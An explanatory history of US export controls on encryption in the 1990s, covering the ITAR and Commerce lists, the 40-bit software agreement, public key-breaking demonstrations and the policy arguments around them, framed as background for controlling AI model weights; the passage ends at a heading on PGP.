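# US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, why they collapsed, and what they imply for controlling AI model weights

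## What was strong encryption, and why did governments want to limit it?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret key can read it. Strong encryption is encryption that no one without the key, including governments, can break in practice. During the 1990s the United States required a license to export it, under the same law that governs weapons exports. The government also promoted products that would have given it a way to read messages. Software companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups fought both policies in what is now called the Crypto Wars, and by January 2000 the government had dropped most of the limits. The dispute has drawn new interest since 2025, when governments began to control the weights of AI models, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Like encryption software, weights are files that anyone who has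 them can copy at almost no cost.

### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a method for turning readable text into unreadable text and back. One of the simplest, described in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so HELLO becomes IFMMP. The recipient moves each letter back one place. The method, or algorithm, is to add a number to each letter's position in the alphabet, and the key is that number, here 1. The sender and recipient could keep the algorithm and change the key to 2 or 17.

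Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper knows the algorithm, since secret algorithms tend to leak. The security therefore has to come from the key alone. The alphabet cipher provides very little security because it has only 25 keys, and a person with a pencil could try them all. Trying every key until one works is called a brute-force search.

Computer ciphers defend against a brute-force search by having a very large number of possible keys. A computer stores a key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the number of bits is the key length. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, which doubles the time the search takes but adds almost nothing to the work of encrypting. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

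The key length needed for strong encryption increases as computers get faster, and a badly designed cipher can be weak at any key length. In the 1990s, companies and officials argued mostly over keys of 40, 56, 64 and 128 bits.

### Two strangers and a public key

Until the 1970s, the ciphers known to the public required the sender and recipient to have the same key, which they had to exchange beforehand by some safe route such as a courier. An army or an embassy could manage this, but a large network of ordinary people could not, because every pair of users needed its own key. A network of *n* users needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for a thousand people.

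Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford University, proposed a way around the problem in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). They observed that people in business often need to talk privately with someone they have never dealt with, and will not wait for a courier to deliver a key. Under their proposal, each user would have a public key, which encrypts messages and can be printed in a directory, and a linked private key, which decrypts them and is kept secret. Anybody could in principle work out the private key from the public one, but the calculation would take far too long to be practical.

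Suppose a customer in Lisbon wants to send her card number to a shop in Ohio that she has never dealt with. The shop's computer has generated a pair of keys, one public and one private, and published the public one. Her computer fetches that key, encrypts the card number with it and sends the result across the open network. An eavesdropper can copy the encrypted message and look up the public key, but only the shop's private key can decrypt the message. The shop encrypts its reply with the customer's public key, so the two can exchange encrypted messages without having shared a secret in advance.

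Public-key methods are slow, so in practice the customer's computer generates a new secret key, encrypts it with the shop's public key and sends it to the shop. Both sides then use that secret key with a fast shared-key cipher for everything else. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) described this combination as ordinary practice in modern cryptography. The customer also needs some assurance that the public key really belongs to the shop, since an impostor who substituted his own key could read everything she sent.

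In 1976 Diffie and Hellman had only partial methods for making such key pairs, and they called the problem largely open. RSA, which became the most popular system, relies on multiplying being easier than factoring. Anyone can multiply the prime numbers 53 and 61 to get 3,233. Finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and with primes hundreds of digits long the difference becomes enormous. The product serves as the public key and the primes as the private key. Nobody had proved that factoring must be hard, and mathematicians kept finding faster ways to do it, so public keys have to be much longer than shared keys. The National Research Council estimated that a 512-bit public key took about as much work to break as a 64-bit shared key.

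### From armies and banks to everyone

The government itself had a large part in bringing good encryption to civilians. In 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a shared-key cipher with a 56-bit key that Horst Feistel and others at IBM had developed. Federal agencies had to use it for information that the law required them to protect but that was not classified. The algorithm was public, so any competent programmer could build it into a product. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, treated DES and public-key cryptography as the two developments that ended the military's near-monopoly. (Diffie and his co-author Susan Landau then worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, and the industry had a clear interest in freer exports.)

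The government first tried to control the research. According to Diffie and Landau, it wanted a legal power over cryptography like the one it claimed over atomic energy, where some information counts as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the United States, hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints on publication. The committee proposed only that authors might voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion. The government could still try to control encryption products. Congress had shown no interest in restricting encryption at home, but existing export laws already covered it.

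The number of people with a use for encryption kept growing. Banks needed it first because they moved money electronically, and other industries followed because they had trade secrets to protect. Users of the earliest computers had mostly worked in one building and known each other by sight, but by the mid-1990s a computer might take requests from a stranger on another continent, over a network that others could tap. Cellular phones broadcast conversations by radio. Personal computers could now encrypt data in software, and browser makers such as Netscape built encryption into programs that people downloaded for other reasons.

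Actual use lagged far behind. As late as 2000, Diffie and Landau judged that cryptography protected only a tiny share of the world's communications. The agencies that wanted limits were mostly trying to prevent a loss they expected but had not yet suffered.

### What the NSA and the FBI feared to lose

The two agencies had different jobs, and encryption threatened them in different ways. The fullest public account is the National Academies Press' *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, the third chapter of the National Research Council's study. Thirteen of the study committee's 16 members were cleared for classified briefings, so its judgements rest on more than the agencies' public statements.

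The NSA gathers signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from intercepted communications. American commanders had relied on it at the Battle of Midway in 1942, and in June 1995 intercepted Serbian communications reportedly gave the first sign that an American pilot, shot down while enforcing a no-fly zone, was still alive. Strong encryption threatened this work by making individual messages unreadable. Some of the traffic that the United States regularly intercepted was already impossible to decrypt by any known method.

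Even weak encryption also threatened the sorting of messages. The committee gave an example in which one message in a thousand is interesting, intercepting a message costs *X* and decrypting one costs *Y*. If analysts can tell at a glance which message matters, each interesting one costs them 1,000*X* + *Y*. If everyone encrypts everything, they must decrypt all thousand, which costs 1,000*X* + 1,000*Y*. Diffie and Landau pointed out that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. While few people encrypt, the encryption itself marks a message as interesting. Once many do, recording every encrypted message fills the interceptor's disks. They estimated that 40-bit encryption on even a few percent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier.

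This explains why the NSA cared about how widely encryption spread as well as how strong it was. Export limits could do little about the major powers, which designed their own ciphers, but they mattered for the many targets who could not do so and would use whatever they could buy. Officials disagreed about how valuable the intelligence was. Presidents praised it warmly, but some less senior officials thought the reports added little to their decisions, and the committee's members who had held high office were divided.

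The FBI worried that encryption would stop it from understanding wiretapped conversations and reading seized records. Federal and state courts authorised only about 1,000 wiretap orders a year, each covering some 2,500 intercepted conversations, but the Bureau regarded wiretaps as the only way to investigate certain drug, terrorism and corruption cases. It also wanted to decrypt conversations as they happened, because an agent trying to prevent a murder could not wait a week for a message, as an intelligence analyst might. In March 1995 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a House subcommittee that unless the government resolved the issue soon, criminals' conversations "will become indecipherable by law enforcement".

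There was little evidence for this at the time. The committee found no sign that criminals' use of digitally encrypted speech had yet caused the police significant trouble. Encrypted files were a more serious problem, because one person can encrypt a file without a partner who has the same software, and investigators relied on seized records far more often than on wiretaps. Freeh cited two recent cases involving encrypted files, a plot in the Philippines to blow up an American airliner and a child pornography investigation. The committee accepted that the problem would grow. But export controls did not suit the FBI's needs well, because American law let anyone in the United States buy and use encryption of any strength. Key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of each user's key so that the government can obtain it, suited them better. The government pursued it alongside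 the controls for much of the decade.

### Delay, and a window on the industry

After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council's committee concluded that the two main purposes of the export controls were to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. A company that wanted to export a product with encryption had to ask for permission and show the government in detail what the product could do. The government's answers then shaped what went on sale abroad.

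Senior intelligence officials acknowledged to the committee that their ability to gather signals intelligence "will inevitably diminish" in the long run, partly because of encryption and partly because of other changes in technology. They hoped only to slow the decline. The eventual spread of strong encryption therefore does not by itself show that the controls failed. Judging the policy also requires asking how long the controls delayed that spread, what drawbacks they had, and whether the agencies could do anything useful with the time. The committee thought that intelligence would suffer unless the agencies found better code-breaking methods, arrangements with foreign governments or new ways of collecting information, all of which take years to develop.

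The two purposes are somewhat uncertain because the committee had to infer them. It could find no clear written statement of national policy on encryption beyond generalities. Diffie and Landau suspected a further motive. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so limiting exports tended to weaken the encryption Americans could buy as well. Diffie and Landau thought the government came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. That would explain the FBI's interest in a policy that officially applied only to exports.

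### Outline, 1991 to 2000

The main events, several of them from the history by Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, who wrote as advocates of strong encryption, are these:

- **1991:** The programmer Phil Zimmermann releases PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it spreads over the internet.
- **1992:** The NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agree on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.
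- **1993:** The White House proposes the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with key escrow built in.
- **1994:** The computer scientist Matt Blaze finds a flaw in Clipper.
- **1995:** A French researcher breaks a 40-bit message by brute force. The administration offers easier export for 64-bit software, provided that the keys are in escrow.
- **1996:** Prosecutors drop their investigation of Zimmermann. President Clinton orders the transfer of most commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient list.
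- **1998:** The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, builds a machine that breaks DES.
- **1999:** In May a federal appeals court rules for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in his challenge to the licensing of encryption source code. In September the White House announces the end of nearly all limits on retail encryption products.
- **2000:** On 14 January the Commerce Department issues the new rules.

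## What did US export law forbid?

The license requirement was not an outright ban. In the early 1990s, the State and Commerce Departments shared the work of deciding which encryption exports to allow. State treated encryption as a weapon, while Commerce handled the products that State had agreed to release. This arrangement lasted until 30 December 1996, when State published a rule in the Federal Register (1996) that kept only military encryption under its control.

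Many exporters misunderstood the system. *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, a 1996 essay by Altman and McGlone, two lawyers who advised exporters, lists the common mistakes. Some people believed that no product with encryption could leave the country, while others believed that a 40-bit product needed no licensing at all.

### Two laws and two lists

The Arms Export Control Act gave the State Department its power over exports, which the department exercised through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These regulations contain the Munitions List, a catalogue of military items ranging from rifles and tanks to nerve gas. Anyone who wanted to export an item on the list needed a specific decision from the department's Office of Defense Trade Controls. Goods with both civilian and military uses, such as vehicles and copying machines, came under the Export Administration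 Act instead. The Commerce Department administered that law through its own regulations and Commerce Control List.

Encryption was on the Munitions List because its buyers after the Second World War were almost all military or governmental. Once civilians wanted it too, officials had trouble separating military from civilian encryption. Diffie and Landau compared the problem with guns, which a government can sort by caliber because hunters use small arms and only armies use artillery. Encryption has no similar dividing line, because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. The buyer's intentions didn't matter under the ITAR either, so an item on the list needed a license even for civilian use.

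The National Research Council set out how the two lists differed in practice:

| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| How the list defines items | Broad categories of "inherently military" goods | Performance limits |
| Approval before export | Needed, usually for each sale | Generally not needed |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
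| Foreign availability | State may consider it or not | Commerce must consider it |
| Review of decisions by a judge | No | Yes |
| Periodic review of the list | No | Required |

The State Department did not have to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers abroad could get an equivalent product from a non-US source. Officials could therefore block a sale they thought militarily unwise even if the customer could buy the same thing from a Swiss or Israeli firm. An exporter who was refused had little recourse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 briefing for members of Congress, courts could not review a decision to put an item on the Munitions List. State did not always explain its refusals, and some of its reasons were classified, so applicants could not legally learn them.

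### What the Munitions List covered

Encryption belonged to Category XIII, "Auxiliary Military Equipment", along with military diving gear, camouflage paint and chemicals that make metal brittle. The regulations published in the Federal Register (1993) covered cryptographic devices, circuits, components and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information or information systems". This definition specified no key length, so it covered weak ciphers as well as strong ones. The 40-bit threshold came from a separate arrangement with the software industry.

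The entry for software covered both source code, the form of a program that people write and read, and object code, the form a computer runs. Officials treated source code more strictly because a buyer could easily modify it. When State transferred control over a product's export to Commerce, it usually did so only for the object code.

The regulations also controlled "technical data", meaning the information needed to design, make, operate or repair an item on the list, such as blueprints and instructions. The definition excluded general principles taught in schools and universities, and anything in the public domain, such as material available in bookstores, in public libraries or at open conferences in the United States.

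The State Department interpreted the public domain rule to exclude encryption software, even programs that people gave away. The rule applied only to technical data, which included software for most military items. Encryption software had its own entry in Category XIII, which made it a defense article, like a rifle.

Phil Karn, an engineer in San Diego, tested the rules with Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of many ciphers. In March 1994 the State Department (1994) ruled that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. In May it ruled that a disk of source code listings from the book needed an export license, noting that each listing had its own file and that a user could easily compile it into a working routine. Karn appealed, and in October the State Department rejected his argument that the disk was also in the public domain.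 He later went to court over the dispute.

State and the NSA even claimed control over some products that contained no encryption. Programs often have a socket, a standard connection point where a user can plug in other software. The agencies held that a program with a socket for encryption had a latent ability to encrypt, and so needed a license. The ITAR did not mention sockets, but according to the National Research Council, companies generally knew of the practice and did not challenge it. To be safe, most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking the identity of computer users, removed both the encryption code and every instruction that called on it.

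### What anyone could do without a license

Americans could use encryption of any strength within the United States and import it freely, although the president had the legal power to restrict imports. Products for use in Canada generally needed no license. A company that made encryption software only for the US market still had to register with the Office of Defense Trade Controls.

Sending an encrypted message abroad was also legal, since the Munitions List covered encryption tools, not the messages encrypted with them. A lawyer in Chicago could send a client in Munich a letter encrypted with a 128-bit key, but not the program to decrypt it. The client had to get a compatible program elsewhere.

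Until 1996 she could not take the program on a business trip without a temporary export license. In February 1994 the administration promised an exemption for personal use, but it took two years to issue it. The final rule required travelers to keep the software with them or locked in a hotel room or safe, and to keep records of each trip for five years.

### When copying a file became an export

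Under the ITAR, exporting meant sending or taking a defense article out of the country "in any manner". Altman and McGlone gave the example of an engineer who absent-mindedly puts floppy disks in a coat pocket and boards a plane. Showing technical data to a foreigner also counted as an export, even if it happened in Boston and the foreigner had a valid work visa. The government had used this rule to restrict papers at scientific meetings inside the United States. Knowledge in a traveler's head was exempt, so a cryptographer could fly to Paris without a license as long as she did not explain controlled technical data there.

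These definitions dated from a time when goods crossed borders on ships and planes, and they fitted the internet badly. Mailing a disk to Berlin was clearly an export. But if a programmer put the same software on a server in California and someone in Berlin downloaded it, it was unclear whether the export happened at the upload or the download, and so which person was the exporter. The National Research Council's committee looked for an official document that settled the question and found none.

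In March 1994 the Office of Defense Trade Controls sent a lawyer a letter that appeared to allow people to post encryption software on an American server if the server refused connections from outside the United States and Canada. It also appeared to allow posting if the owner kept the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, and published the current name in a file stating that the software was for American and Canadian use only. Visitors had to open that file to find the software, but nothing stopped them from ignoring the restriction. The letter gave no formal protection to anyone else, and under the ITAR such advice did not bind the State Department even toward the person who had asked for it.

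Running an open server thus carried a legal risk that nobody could measure, and the criminal penalties were severe. In Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the licensing rules, federal judge Patel nevertheless held that the term "export" was not unconstitutionally vague.

### Asking for the lighter list

A company could file a commodity jurisdiction request, which asked the State Department to rule that the Commerce Department controlled the export of its product. The applicant submitted seven sets of documents describing the product and the history of its design and use. State consulted the Defense and Commerce departments and promised a preliminary answer within ten working days. If State had not decided after 45 days, the applicant could ask for faster treatment. An applicant who lost could appeal to a more senior official and then to an assistant secretary of state.

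Success meant that the government reviewed the product only once, so the company no longer needed a new approval for each sale. In practice, the NSA largely made the decision. Altman and McGlone wrote that State relied almost entirely on the NSA to determine which products needed a license, though State sometimes refused an export that the NSA would have allowed, particularly to China. When Karn (1994) requested a quick ruling on his disk, for example, he addressed the fax to both a major at the State Department and a coordinator for such requests at the NSA.

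### The 1992 agreement

Mass-market software was the hardest product to license, because a company selling through shops does not know who its customers are. The National Research Council's chronology shows State releasing general-purpose software case by case from 1990, but companies had no standard they could design a product to meet until July 1992. That month the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the government under which some mass-market software moved to Commerce almost automatically. Reason's *Code Words* (1992), a magazine article from that autumn, overstated the earlier restrictions when it described the NSA's practice as an effective ban on exporting any product with cryptography.

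The agreement applied to RC2 and RC4, two shared-key ciphers that belonged to the company RSA Data Security. A program qualified only if it met these conditions:

- It encrypted data with RC2 or RC4 and a 40-bit key.
- If it contained both ciphers, no data could pass through both.
- It exchanged keys by means of a public key of at most 512 bits, a shared-key cipher of at most 64 bits, or both.
- Neither the user nor another program could alter the encryption, the key exchange or the size of the keys.

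Each condition blocked a way around the 40-bit limit. Without them, a company could have encrypted everything twice to get more strength out of two weak ciphers, or shipped a 40-bit program with a hidden setting for 128 bits. The cap on the public key gave an eavesdropper another way to read messages. Someone who broke the recipient's public key could read every message whose key it protected, instead of the single message unlocked by finding a 40-bit key.

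The State Department used a "vector test" to check compliance. It sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result, and the product qualified if the result matched the correct answer. The detailed conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter rather than the Federal Register, so the department could change them without asking for public comment.

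The National Research Council's committee found no analysis explaining why the limit was 40 bits and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. Garfinkel's 1992 news report, *NSA allows encryption*, quoted critics who already thought the limit was too low.

### Exemptions for banks and American firms abroad

The ITAR also left nine kinds of encryption product to the Commerce Department, whatever their key length. The most important was machines and software that handled only banking or money transactions. Officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection, and banks were the main customers for encryption when officials wrote the rule. The list also included products that only checked passwords or only proved that nobody had altered a message, as well as pay television decoders and antivirus software.

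These exemptions depended on what a product did, but according to Altman and McGlone, the NSA and the Commerce Department usually asked how strong its encryption was too. Very strong encryption in a simple product suggested that the maker had another use in mind.

State also followed some unwritten practices. It generally licensed stronger encryption, often 56-bit DES and occasionally longer keys, for American companies' foreign offices and subsidiaries and for banks' general communications. But a seller could not always tell in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled, and State could refuse a license even when the customer clearly was. According to an entry in EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive*, State refused in March 1996 to let Karn export software with triple-DES, a stronger form of DES, to an American company's foreign branch that Americans owned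 and staffed.

### Selling a 128-bit mail program in Germany

Suppose that in early 1996 a small Oregon company has written an email program that encrypts messages with a 128-bit key. American shops stock it, and the company wants to sell it in German shops too.

The program is on the Munitions List because it keeps messages secret and none of the nine exemptions fits. If it only signed messages to prove who wrote them, without hiding their contents, it would fall under the Commerce Department instead. The company still needs approval to sell to an ally, though it is more likely to get it.

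The company can file a commodity jurisdiction request, which asks the State Department to move the product to the Commerce Department's list. A 128-bit product doesn't qualify for the quick process introduced in 1992, so the company must use the ordinary one. State will probably refuse, because it keeps most products with keys longer than 40 bits on its own list.

The company could then apply for a license to export the program unchanged. The State Department usually decided within a few weeks, but talks with the NSA came first and could take much longer. The application had to name the customers, and the contract had to forbid them to pass the program on. From September 1994, a single approval could cover shipments to a list of customers in approved countries. Licensing could work for sales to a German bank or the Frankfurt office of an American manufacturer, but not for sales through a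 shop in Hamburg, which could not name its buyers in advance.

To sell the program in shops abroad, the company can make a second version. Its programmers replace the cipher with 40-bit RC4, cut the public key to 512 bits and lock the settings. The program passes the vector test, comes under the Commerce Department's control and goes on sale in Hamburg. The company now has to maintain two versions that can decrypt each other's messages, and a message between an American customer and a German one has only 40-bit protection. Netscape did something similar with its browser. The boxed version for the United States and Canada offered up to 128-bit encryption, while the version that anyone could download had weaker encryption.

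The company's last option is to remove the encryption. It cannot leave a socket where German users could plug in their own, because that would put the program back on the Munitions List. It could sell the source code of the stripped program to a German firm that adds its own encryption, which the National Research Council's committee thought was apparently legal. But its engineers could not help add the encryption without the State Department's approval, because the ITAR counted such help as an export, called a "defense service".

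## How much protection did a 40-bit key give?

By the mid-1990s a 40-bit key could keep out a snooper with one home computer, but a student with access to a university's machines could find it in about a week. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. The National Research Council described a program that tested about 830,000 keys a second when an MIT undergraduate ran it on a single graphics computer in January 1996. At that speed, trying every key takes about 15 days, and finding the right one takes half that on average. A 56-bit key would take 65,536 times as long at the same speed.

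| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 830,000 keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

A brute-force search is also easy to divide among computers, since two can each take half the keys and finish in half the time. The protection therefore depended on how many machines an attacker could borrow or buy, and between 1995 and 1999 several people set out to show that few were needed.

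### Breaking a Netscape order

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a member of the cypherpunks mailing list for pro-encryption programmers, recorded an encrypted order from a fictitious customer to Netscape's online shop and challenged others to decrypt it. Only 40 bits of the key were secret.

Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, wrote a program that divided the keys among many machines. He reported in *SSL message broken* (1995) that he ran it on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions while most of their users were on vacation. The program averaged 850,000 keys a second and found the key in eight days, after trying a little more than half the possible keys.

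Another team had beaten him by two hours. Doligez acknowledged them in answers to journalists that he posted as *press conf*, where he also corrected the number of machines to 112 and noted that some were quite old. According to Clayton's survey of such searches, *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, the winners began with the wrong half of the keys and had to try more than 99.6 percent of them.

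Netscape answered that Doligez had read one message, and that the next would take another eight days. According to the news report *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), the company put the cost of the computing at about $10,000 and pointed out that there were cheaper ways to steal credit card numbers. Doligez largely agreed, and thought the browser was still fairly safe for card numbers, though not for a bank password. He objected that exportable encryption was supposed to be easy for governments to break but too hard for amateurs, and an amateur had broken it.

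Five months later, the MIT student Andrew Twyman broke a 40-bit key on a single $83,000 computer. The computer's manufacturer spread that price over a three-year life and calculated a cost of $584 per key, in a press release that Golombek (1996) posted as *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*. The company had an interest in a low figure because it was selling the machine, and it left out electricity and labor, but even a generous allowance for both would have left the cost far below Netscape's $10,000 estimate.

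In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for finding keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997) that he had found the 40-bit key in under three and a half hours, revealing the message "This is why you should use a longer key." He used about 250 idle workstations, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour, and found the key after searching about a third of the possibilities.

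Paul Strassmann, who wrote on information warfare, objected that a real eavesdropper would not have had Goldberg's advantages, since RSA had told contestants which cipher it used, how long the key was and how the message began. Burt Kaliski, chief scientist at RSA's research laboratory, replied in *Further to Goldberg's Cracking Accomplishments* (1997) that the search would take less than half a percent more work if the searcher knew only that the message was ordinary English text. Computers store such text in bytes that always start with a 0. A wrong key produces gibberish, and eight bytes of gibberish all start with a 0 only once in 256 tries. The searcher can therefore discard nearly every wrong key at once and test the rest on the next part of the message.

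### From 40 bits to 56

RSA's contests also covered DES, the government's 56-bit standard. Here are the main public searches for keys of both lengths, with figures mostly from Clayton.

| Date | Key | Who and with what | Time | Share of keys searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit | Doligez, 112 machines | 8 days | Just over half |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 200 volunteers, on a second Netscape message | 32 hours | 47% |
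| January 1996 | 40-bit | Twyman, one graphics computer | Under 8 days | Not reported |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | Goldberg, about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | About a third |
| 1997 | 56-bit | Internet volunteers, up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 3 months | 52% |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit | distributed.net, a volunteer network | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | EFF's purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 25% |
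| January 1999 | 56-bit | EFF's machine and distributed.net | 22 hours | 22% |

Unlike the earlier efforts, the 1998 machine was built only to search for DES keys. Its builders' account, *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, describes more than 1,800 custom chips on 27 circuit boards, housed in six recycled computer cabinets and controlled by an ordinary PC. The chips could also search for a key when the operator knew only what kind of characters the message contained, which was the situation Strassmann had worried about. The project cost less than $250,000, most of it for design work that a second machine would not have needed.

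According to EFF, the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second. It would have found any 40-bit key in at most 12 seconds. Finding the 56-bit key in 56 hours was lucky, since testing every possible key would have taken more than nine days and an average search would have taken nearly five. Whitfield Diffie thought the machine mattered more than the volunteer efforts because nobody can hide an internet collaboration of thousands of people, so nobody can use one to read real secrets.

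Six months later EFF's machine joined nearly 100,000 PCs in the distributed.net network. EFF (1999) reported that together they were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found the key.

### How long should a key have been?

In November 1995 seven cryptographers and computer scientists met in Chicago to work out what key length would protect a business. Blaze and colleagues published the result the following January. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that wanted looser controls, had paid for the meeting, and one of the seven, Ronald Rivest, had co-founded RSA Data Security. But readers could check their method. They estimated how much various attackers could spend, what equipment the money would buy, and how quickly that equipment would find a key.

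A hacker with no money could scavenge time on other people's computers. With a few hundred dollars he could buy an FPGA, a chip that its owner can program for one task, which tested DES keys about 1,000 times as fast as a PC. Organizations with large budgets could order custom chips, which were faster still and cost only about $10 each in quantity. These are the authors' estimates of the average search time, and of the key length that would have kept each attacker out in late 1995:

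| Attacker | Budget and tool | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Scavenged computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker | $400, FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000, FPGAs | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000, custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million, custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
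| Intelligence agency | $300 million, custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

A hacker who kept a $400 chip running for three years could break 40-bit keys for eight cents each. Five months earlier, Netscape had put the cost at $10,000 per key.

Some of these estimates of attack speed were too high. Clayton judged the FPGA speeds optimistic, though only by the equivalent of a couple of bits. RC4, the cipher in Netscape's exported browser, also takes longer than DES to set up for each new key. "Minimal Key Lengths" allowed that this could add up to about eight bits of effective length, which would turn the small business's 12 minutes into about two days. The custom-chip figures were also optimistic. EFF's machine, built for roughly the corporate department's budget, took nearly five days on average to find a 56-bit DES key, where the paper had predicted three hours, a difference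 of about five bits. After any of these corrections, a determined small business could still break a 40-bit key.

The paper recommended keys of at least 90 bits for new systems. It started from 75 bits, a length at which the intelligence agency in the table would need 70 days and about $19 million to find each key. It then added about 14 bits to cover the next 20 years, assuming that the computing power available for a given sum doubles every 18 months, a rule of thumb known as Moore's law. As the paper pointed out, a 128-bit key takes hardly more computing to use than a 40-bit one, so only the export rules gave a software company a reason to choose the weaker key. The government had chosen 80 bits for the cipher in its own key escrow system.

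### The weak public key

The 1992 agreement between the government and the software industry had also capped public keys at 512 bits. Trying every possible value of a number that size is infeasible, but an attacker can factor it, and both factoring methods and computers had been improving.

The best method looks for two square numbers whose difference is a multiple of the public key. For example, if the key is 3,233, then 57² − 4² = 3,233, so the secret primes are 57 − 4 = 53 and 57 + 4 = 61. For a 155-digit key, the hard part is collecting enough partial results to build such a pair of squares, and many computers can share that work.

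*Factorization of a 512-bit RSA Modulus* (Cavallar, Lioen and colleagues, 2000) describes a seven-month project completed on 22 August 1999. About 300 PCs and workstations in six countries spent 3.7 months collecting partial results, and a Cray supercomputer spent ten days combining them. A press release from the researchers' institute in Amsterdam, which Hirschfeld (1999) posted as *RSA-155 factored last weekend*, put the computing time at less than 2 percent of what the DES challenge had needed. By that measure, a 512-bit public key was about as hard to break as a 50-bit shared key.

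Factoring a 512-bit public key took seven months, compared with the three and a half hours Goldberg needed to break a 40-bit key. But factoring a shop's key would expose every customer's order, including any an eavesdropper had already recorded. Cavallar and colleagues wrote that 512-bit keys protected 95 percent of electronic commerce outside the United States, and they blamed the old American export rules.

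### Why the limit got weaker every year

The agreement fixed the limit at 40 bits, so the protection it allowed shrank as computers improved. Under Moore's law a key loses one bit of protection every 18 months, so by January 1997 a 40-bit key protected a message about as well as a 37-bit key had when the agreement began in July 1992. The computing power amateurs used grew much faster than that. Goldberg's network was about 33 times as fast as Doligez's machines had been 17 months earlier. Moore's law accounts for only a doubling, and the rest came from using more and better machines at once. Officials would have had to raise the limit regularly to keep the protection constant.

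The protection was also low from the start. Blaze and colleagues estimated that in 1995 a hacker with a $400 chip could read messages encrypted with a 40-bit key. By their estimates, a key of between 50 and 75 bits would have kept that hacker out and still let a rich intelligence agency read any message it chose.

The volume of traffic probably explains some of the difference. The NSA had to sort through a great deal of it to find the messages it wanted, and on the same estimates it could break about 5,000 messages a second with 40-bit keys but only 7,200 a day with 56-bit keys. This is a guess, because the National Research Council committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit figure. The committee reported a common suspicion that the NSA would never approve an export it couldn't easily break. It observed that the government and industry could never agree on a key length if people took approval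 of any length as proof that it was weak.

### The same results, opposite conclusions

Goldberg and EFF took the demonstrations as proof that the export limits left people unprotected and had to be lifted, while officials used them to argue for keeping controls. In March 1997, William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, cited Goldberg's result at a House subcommittee hearing on a bill that would have ended most of the limits. His *Prepared Statement* (1997) estimated how long the same 250 workstations would need to break longer keys. A 56-bit key would take them 41 years on average, and a 128-bit key 13 trillion times the age of the universe. Crowell concluded that the police could not rely on brute force, and that arguments over key length distracted from building a system for managing and recovering keys.

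In his *Prepared Statement* (1997), Robert Litt of the Justice Department cited an NSA estimate that a $30 million supercomputer would need an average of a year and 87 days to find one DES key. Wiretaps that American courts authorized in 1995 intercepted more than two million communications, and each encrypted one would need its own key search.

EFF built its machine to rebut claims like this, and it succeeded against Litt's estimate. The machine was almost a hundred times as fast as his supercomputer and cost less than a hundredth as much. But Litt's conclusion about the police did not depend on that estimate. At nearly five days per key, EFF's machine could have read fewer than 80 messages a year.

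Critics asked whether a thief could read one valuable message, while officials asked whether the police could read all the messages a court let them intercept. Longer keys would hinder thieves but also the police. Litt added that it would always be cheaper to lengthen a key than to build a computer that could break it, so he expected the police to lose any race between key length and computing power. Shorter keys were a poor remedy even for him, because a criminal with the same chips as the police could read the same messages. Officials therefore favored key recovery, a later form of key escrow, which would spare the government from having to search for the key.

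## How did PGP spread outside the United States?

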